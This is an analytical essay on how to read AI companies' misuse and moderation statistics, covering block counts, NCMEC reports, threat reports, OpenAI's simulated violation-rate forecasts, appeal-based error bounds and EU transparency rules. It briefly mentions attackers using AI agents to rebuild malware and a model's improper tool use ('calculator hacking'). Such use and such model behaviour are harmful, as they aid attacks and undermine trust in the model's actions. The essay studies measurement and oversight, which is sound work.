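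Counts of blocked requests are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. The increase mostly reflects OpenAI's deliberate choice to block more cautiously, which it acknowledges can create friction for benign users. OpenAI doesn't report how much of the additional blocked activity was malicious.

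OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). The number would rise if more users threatened violence, but also if OpenAI began referring less serious threats.

### Child-safety reports

Anthropic's figures on child sexual abuse material are more informative because they are broken down by detection method. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse:

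| How Anthropic found the material | Reports |
|---|---|
| Hash matching | 12,614 |
| Classifier for new material | 2,018 |
| Other reports, such as grooming or trafficking | 193 |

These add up to 14,825, which is 254 fewer than the total, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

Hash matching compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image with the fingerprints of known abuse images. It makes few mistakes but can't find an image that nobody has cataloged. The classifier looks for uncataloged images. Anthropic counts a classifier find only when hash matching did not identify the material. The two lists therefore have no overlap, so the Lincoln-Petersen capture-recapture method can't estimate how much material both methods missed.

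Anthropic could get some of the missing information by running its classifier on the images that hash matching had already found. Suppose the classifier recognized 90% of them. If it were equally good at recognizing new images, its 2,018 reports would imply that it had missed about 220 more. The actual number missed would probably be higher, because developers often train classifiers on known images, which makes those images easier to recognize than new ones.

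Anthropic's reports to NCMEC have also risen steeply. In the first half of 2025, it reported 613 pieces of content, and hash matching was the only detection method it described. A year later, hash matching alone led to 12,614 reports, about 20 times as many, so the new classifier explains little of the increase. More users, more image uploads and larger databases of known images could all have contributed. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports, and a single report can cover several images.

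### Threat reports

Threat reports describe individual operations in detail. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud, biological misuse and illicit distillation (using a model's replies to train a competing model). One espionage group used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. But Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and novel, so they don't show how common such operations are.

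Only one of the cases, which concerned distillation, involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. The rule of three doesn't give an upper limit on misuse of these models here, because investigators selected the cases. It would if Anthropic had found no misuse in a random sample of the models' users. Anthropic points to the models' strong cyber safeguards, which may well have deterred attackers. But some attackers may have preferred other models, and others may have gone unnoticed.

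Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It leaves out accounts that Anthropic did not catch and those it had too little detail on to assess their techniques. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used AI to prepare for an attack, for example by writing malware, and 54 (6.5%) used it to move deeper into a network they had already broken into.

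This selection could change the percentages a lot. Suppose 1,000 accounts on the invented platform belong to cyberattackers. 400 of them write malware, and the other 600 do other things, such as researching targets. Malware is easier to recognize, so the company catches and documents 30% of the malware writers but only 10% of the others. Its study would then include 120 malware writers and 60 other attackers. Malware writers would make up 67% of the accounts in the study but only 40% of the attackers on the platform.

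The study's trends have the same weakness. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but the same rise would occur if attackers hadn't changed and higher-risk accounts had become 2.6 times as likely to enter the study, relative to lower-risk ones. This could happen if investigators began concentrating on serious cases. Anthropic suggests that the "broader population" of attackers is moving toward more advanced techniques, which is plausible, but a selected group of accounts can't establish it.

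The way accounts were selected may also bias comparisons among the 832. Anthropic found that the least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, and concluded that the number of techniques is no longer a good guide to skill. But an unskilled attacker who tried only two techniques might not have left enough detail to be included, so the average for unskilled attackers could be too high.

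OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) consists of case studies and doesn't attempt percentages like these. OpenAI is also careful about the evidence for each case. In one romance scam run from Cambodia, the scammers' messages to ChatGPT suggested they were talking to hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI warns that it could not verify this because its main source was the scammers' own messages.

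Another case shows that the number of banned accounts can be a poor measure of an operation's scale. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The person had asked for help planning an influence campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The person later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help in planning it. The reports also described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake social media accounts and AI models that the staff ran themselves. In OpenAI's statistics, all of this would count as one banned account and at least one refused request.

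### Estimated rates in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI also publishes estimates based on a sample of ordinary traffic. They appear in some of its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduced them as a pilot in March. It estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies would not violate the harassment policy, which means about 47 in every 100,000 would.

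OpenAI makes these forecasts before a model's release, in four steps:

1. It draws a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the previous model.
2. It removes the last reply from each conversation and has the new model write a replacement.
3. An automated grader marks whether the new reply breaks each policy.
4. The share of replies that break a policy is the forecast for the new model.

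For GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, OpenAI forecast about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. It also forecast that 0.07% of replies would contain disallowed sexual content, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5, and that 0.02% would be disallowed responses about mental health, down from 0.03%. Only these changes were statistically significant. OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold of 10% and didn't correct for testing many categories, so with ten categories, about one result would be expected to be significant by chance.

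OpenAI checks the method by comparing simulated replies with real ones. For GPT-5.5, the simulated and real rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2. Forecasts for new models have been less accurate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that they were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking", an improper use of a tool, per 100,000 replies. The rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

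These comparisons use the same grader for simulated and real replies, so they test the simulation but not the grader. If the grader wrongly marked 5 in every 100,000 acceptable replies as harassment, the simulated and real rates would be too high by the same amount, and the forecast would still look accurate. OpenAI acknowledges that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviors.

The harassment estimates in the two system cards, 47 per 100,000 in March and 8.6 in July, also don't establish that harassment fell by 80%. OpenAI changed its simulation so much between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 that it doesn't consider even those two releases' estimates comparable. Comparisons within one card, such as the one for sexual content, are safer because OpenAI applied the same method to both models.

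Most importantly for prevalence, these are rates of violating replies, not of malicious requests. The two are related as follows:

violating replies = π × share of malicious requests that get one + (1 − π) × share of benign requests that get one

Suppose all 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 were replies to malicious requests. If the model gave a violating reply to one in ten such requests, their prevalence would be 0.086%, and if it did so for one in 100, their prevalence would be 0.86%. OpenAI doesn't publish how often its model gives violating replies to malicious requests, so readers can't choose between these figures. Some of the violations may also be the model's mistakes in response to harmless requests.

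A model that refused more prohibited requests would lower the rate of violating replies even if users kept sending the same requests. The invented platform receives 9,000 plainly prohibited requests and refuses 90% of them, which leaves 900 violating replies, or 0.009% of all replies. If a new model refused 99%, the rate would fall to 0.0009%, but the platform would still receive 9,000 prohibited requests.

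The sample also leaves out traffic where malicious users could be more common. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and excluded conversations with images or other media. The research behind the method also excluded Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Someone planning a crime has reason to opt out of data sharing or use a Temporary Chat.

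OpenAI could estimate the prevalence of malicious requests much more accurately from the conversations it already samples. It would need to add a grader that judges the user's request instead of the model's reply, and have people check some of the labels. Its October 2025 estimates for users in distress show that it can publish rates of this kind.

OpenAI's next major system card, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), does not repeat the GPT-5.6 forecasts. For disallowed content, it reports results on deliberately difficult prompts and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic." It does use simulation, but to look for misbehavior by the model in more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks.

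### Public chat datasets

Outside researchers can read real conversations in a few public collections. The best known are LMSYS-Chat-1M (2023), with a million conversations from a website where people try out and compare chatbots, and WildChat (2024), with a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. Anyone can label these conversations using their own definition of a malicious request and publish every step, which outsiders can't do with a company's private logs.

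However, the people in these collections chose to take part, which could bias an estimate in either direction. Someone who wants to test a chatbot's limits might prefer a free research site to a personal account that a company could ban, but someone with a serious criminal plan would probably avoid a site that announces it will share the conversation. The collections also mostly predate AI agents, so they contain few requests of the kind Anthropic's recent threat reports describe.

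The prevalence in such a collection is therefore a poor substitute for the prevalence on a commercial service. *PreAct-Bench* took its 8% share of malicious queries from research collections. That is 80 times the invented platform's prevalence, and converting one figure into the other would require knowing how the users differ. Public collections are more useful for comparing models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that simulations based on WildChat gave weaker but still informative predictions of how GPT models would misbehave on ChatGPT.

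### Bounds from appeals and reports

Published counts can support firmer conclusions if readers treat them as limits. Agarwal and colleagues set out how to do this in their theoretical paper of November 2026. When a company reverses a removal on appeal, it concedes that the removal was wrong. The number of reversals, R, is therefore a lower bound on the number of wrongful removals, F. If a share ε of the reversals are not real concessions, for example because the company restored some content as a gesture of goodwill, then:

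F ≥ (1 − ε)R

People who appeal are not typical of everyone affected, so R would be a poor estimate of F, but it is still a lower bound. If most wronged users never appeal, R will be far below F. A company can also check the bound at any time, because later appeals can only raise it.

The bound holds only if every reversal belongs to one of the removals in the count, the company counts each removal once, and the second reviewer applies the same rule to the same evidence. If a user wins an appeal by providing new information, the original decision may have been reasonable.

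The same reasoning applies to bans. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic issued 11.4 million bans and overturned 42,000. If the same conditions hold, at least 0.37% of its bans were wrong, so their precision was at most 99.63%.

The first condition probably doesn't hold exactly, because Anthropic reports bans and overturned bans by calendar period. Some of the 42,000 could be for accounts banned in 2025. The effect is likely to be small. In the two earliest periods, the number of bans Anthropic overturned was about 0.14% of the number it issued, and the same share of the 1.45 million bans in late 2025 would be only about 2,000. Appeals won on new evidence could matter more. For example, a user whose connection made them appear to be in an unsupported country might win by proving where they live. If a third of the overturned bans were like this, the bound would fall to 0.25%.

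The true error rate could be much higher than the bound, because only 398,000 users appealed and about 11 million bans went unchallenged. If 10.6% of all bans were wrong, the same share that Anthropic overturned on appeal, there would be 1.2 million wrongful bans. That is probably too high, because people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, and someone running thousands of automated accounts is unlikely to bother. Anthropic could estimate the error rate by having reviewers re-examine 1,000 randomly chosen bans. If they found that 5% were wrong, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points.

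The bound has risen over time, but this doesn't prove that bans have become less accurate:

| Period | Bans | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Lower bound on wrongful bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

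Users were only slightly more likely to appeal in 2026 than in 2024, so nearly all of the rise comes from appeals succeeding more often. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously. A company can also lower the bound by granting fewer appeals, so a fall would not by itself show that it was making fewer mistakes.

Agarwal and colleagues mainly intend the bound as a way to check companies' promises. Suppose a company with Anthropic's figures had promised in advance that at most 0.3% of its bans would be wrong. The appeals would show that it had broken this promise, unless more than 19% of the overturned bans were not real concessions. If it had promised at most 1%, the figures would not show whether it had kept its promise.

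A similar bound applies to misses. If C is the number of violations that a company initially left up and then removed after someone reported them, the company missed at least that many. When T is the number of violations it caught itself, and δ is the share of C that were not real misses:

detection rate ≤ T / (T + (1 − δ)C)

In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a platform removes a million items and later confirms that it missed 140,000 violations. Even if every removal was correct, the platform caught at most 87.7% of violations, so it can't have met a 95% target.

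On the invented platform, the company caught 8,000 malicious conversations and knew of 200 misses, which gave a detection rate of 97.6%. That figure is misleading as an estimate, because the true rate is 80%, but it is correct as an upper limit. The limit is valid only if T includes every correct catch. If another team had caught 1,000 more and the company left them out of T, the limit could be too low.

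The second bound will usually be weak for chatbots, because few people can see a private conversation and report it. Victims, the police and other companies can confirm some cases that a company missed. Without any such cases, the upper limit on the detection rate is 100%.

Suppose reviewers audit a random sample of removals and get a 97.5% upper confidence limit of 20,000 wrongful removals in total, but users win 25,000 appeals. Agarwal and colleagues show that this contradiction is evidence of a problem with the audit or the records, not of poor moderation. A sound audit's upper limit rises when moderation gets worse, so the number of successful appeals would exceed it at most 2.5% of the time, however many mistakes the company made.

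### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report how they moderate content and to give indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the European Commission's reporting templates ask for the accuracy, precision and recall of automatic removals, and for the method behind each figure. Recall is the detection rate, so to measure it companies need a way to find violations they missed, such as the stratified sampling that Wei and colleagues tested.

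However, the law doesn't define accuracy. A company could re-examine a random sample of its decisions, which would give a meaningful figure. It could also count every decision that nobody successfully appealed as accurate. By this definition, Anthropic's worldwide bans in early 2026 would be 99.6% accurate, and rejecting every appeal would raise the figure to 100%. A company could even describe its accuracy in words, without giving a figure. The law also doesn't require companies to set a target in advance, so there is usually no target that appeal results could contradict.

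The number of appeals in the EU is large enough for such checks to be useful. Agarwal and colleagues cite Commission figures for the law's first two years, in which users contested about 165 million moderation decisions through companies' own complaint systems and won about 30% of the time, or nearly 50 million reversals. The error rate across all decisions may differ from 30%, because users choose which decisions to contest.

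Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) shows how poorly this system fits a chatbot. Anthropic calls the template format "not always suitable" for such a service. The filing covers May to December 2025 and only the parts of Claude.ai that fall within the law's scope. In it, Anthropic reports on its own detection systems and on web addresses that its search provider blocked at its direction. The filing's eight-month period doesn't match the half-years used in Anthropic's ban counts, so readers can't combine the two sets of figures.

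The templates cover content that a service removes, but a chatbot company usually responds to a malicious request by refusing it. Even if the templates fitted better, a company could fill in every field without estimating how many malicious requests it received.

### What a usable disclosure would contain

Agarwal and colleagues list what a company has to publish before outsiders can check its moderation figures. The list includes the exact set of decisions, how many of them users could appeal, how many of those same decisions the company reversed, how many misses it confirmed, and a target set in advance. A prevalence estimate needs a few more items. The invented platform could publish everything essential in one short table, assuming that its reviewers read all the flagged conversations and a random sample of the others:

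| Item | What the platform would publish |
|---|---|
| Definition | Conversations whose sender, in a trained reviewer's judgment, more likely than not intends harm, under the policy in force on a stated date |
| Traffic covered | 10,000,000 logged conversations |
| Traffic not covered | 5,000,000 conversations under zero retention |
| Flagged conversations | 27,980, of which reviewers confirmed 8,000 as malicious |
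| Random sample of unflagged conversations | 9,180, of which 2 were malicious |
| Estimated malicious total | About 10,200 (95% interval: 8,300 to 15,800) |
| Estimated detection rate | 79% (95% interval: 50% to 97%) |
| Reviewer errors | How often a second reviewer, who couldn't see the first label, disagreed |
| Bans | Number by reason and month, with active accounts, appeals and reversals for those same bans |

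The interval for the detection rate is very wide, but readers would learn much more from it than from a ban count. They could see that the uncertainty comes from finding only two misses and that a larger sample would reduce it. When the company changed its policy or classifier, it could apply both the old and new versions to the same month of traffic so that readers could separate the effect of the change from a real trend.

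Companies have some good reasons to limit what they publish. A detection rate for a narrow category, such as requests about one type of malware, could tell attackers where the safeguards are weak. Publishing rates for broad categories a few months late would reduce this risk. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that public targets also give companies a reason to promise very little, and suggest requiring companies to publish the same targets they use internally.

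Some improvements would require no new measurement. Anthropic could divide its 11.4 million bans by reason and report appeals by the date of the ban. Prevalence would still be unknown, but readers could tell how many bans were for malicious use and how many were for living in an unsupported country.
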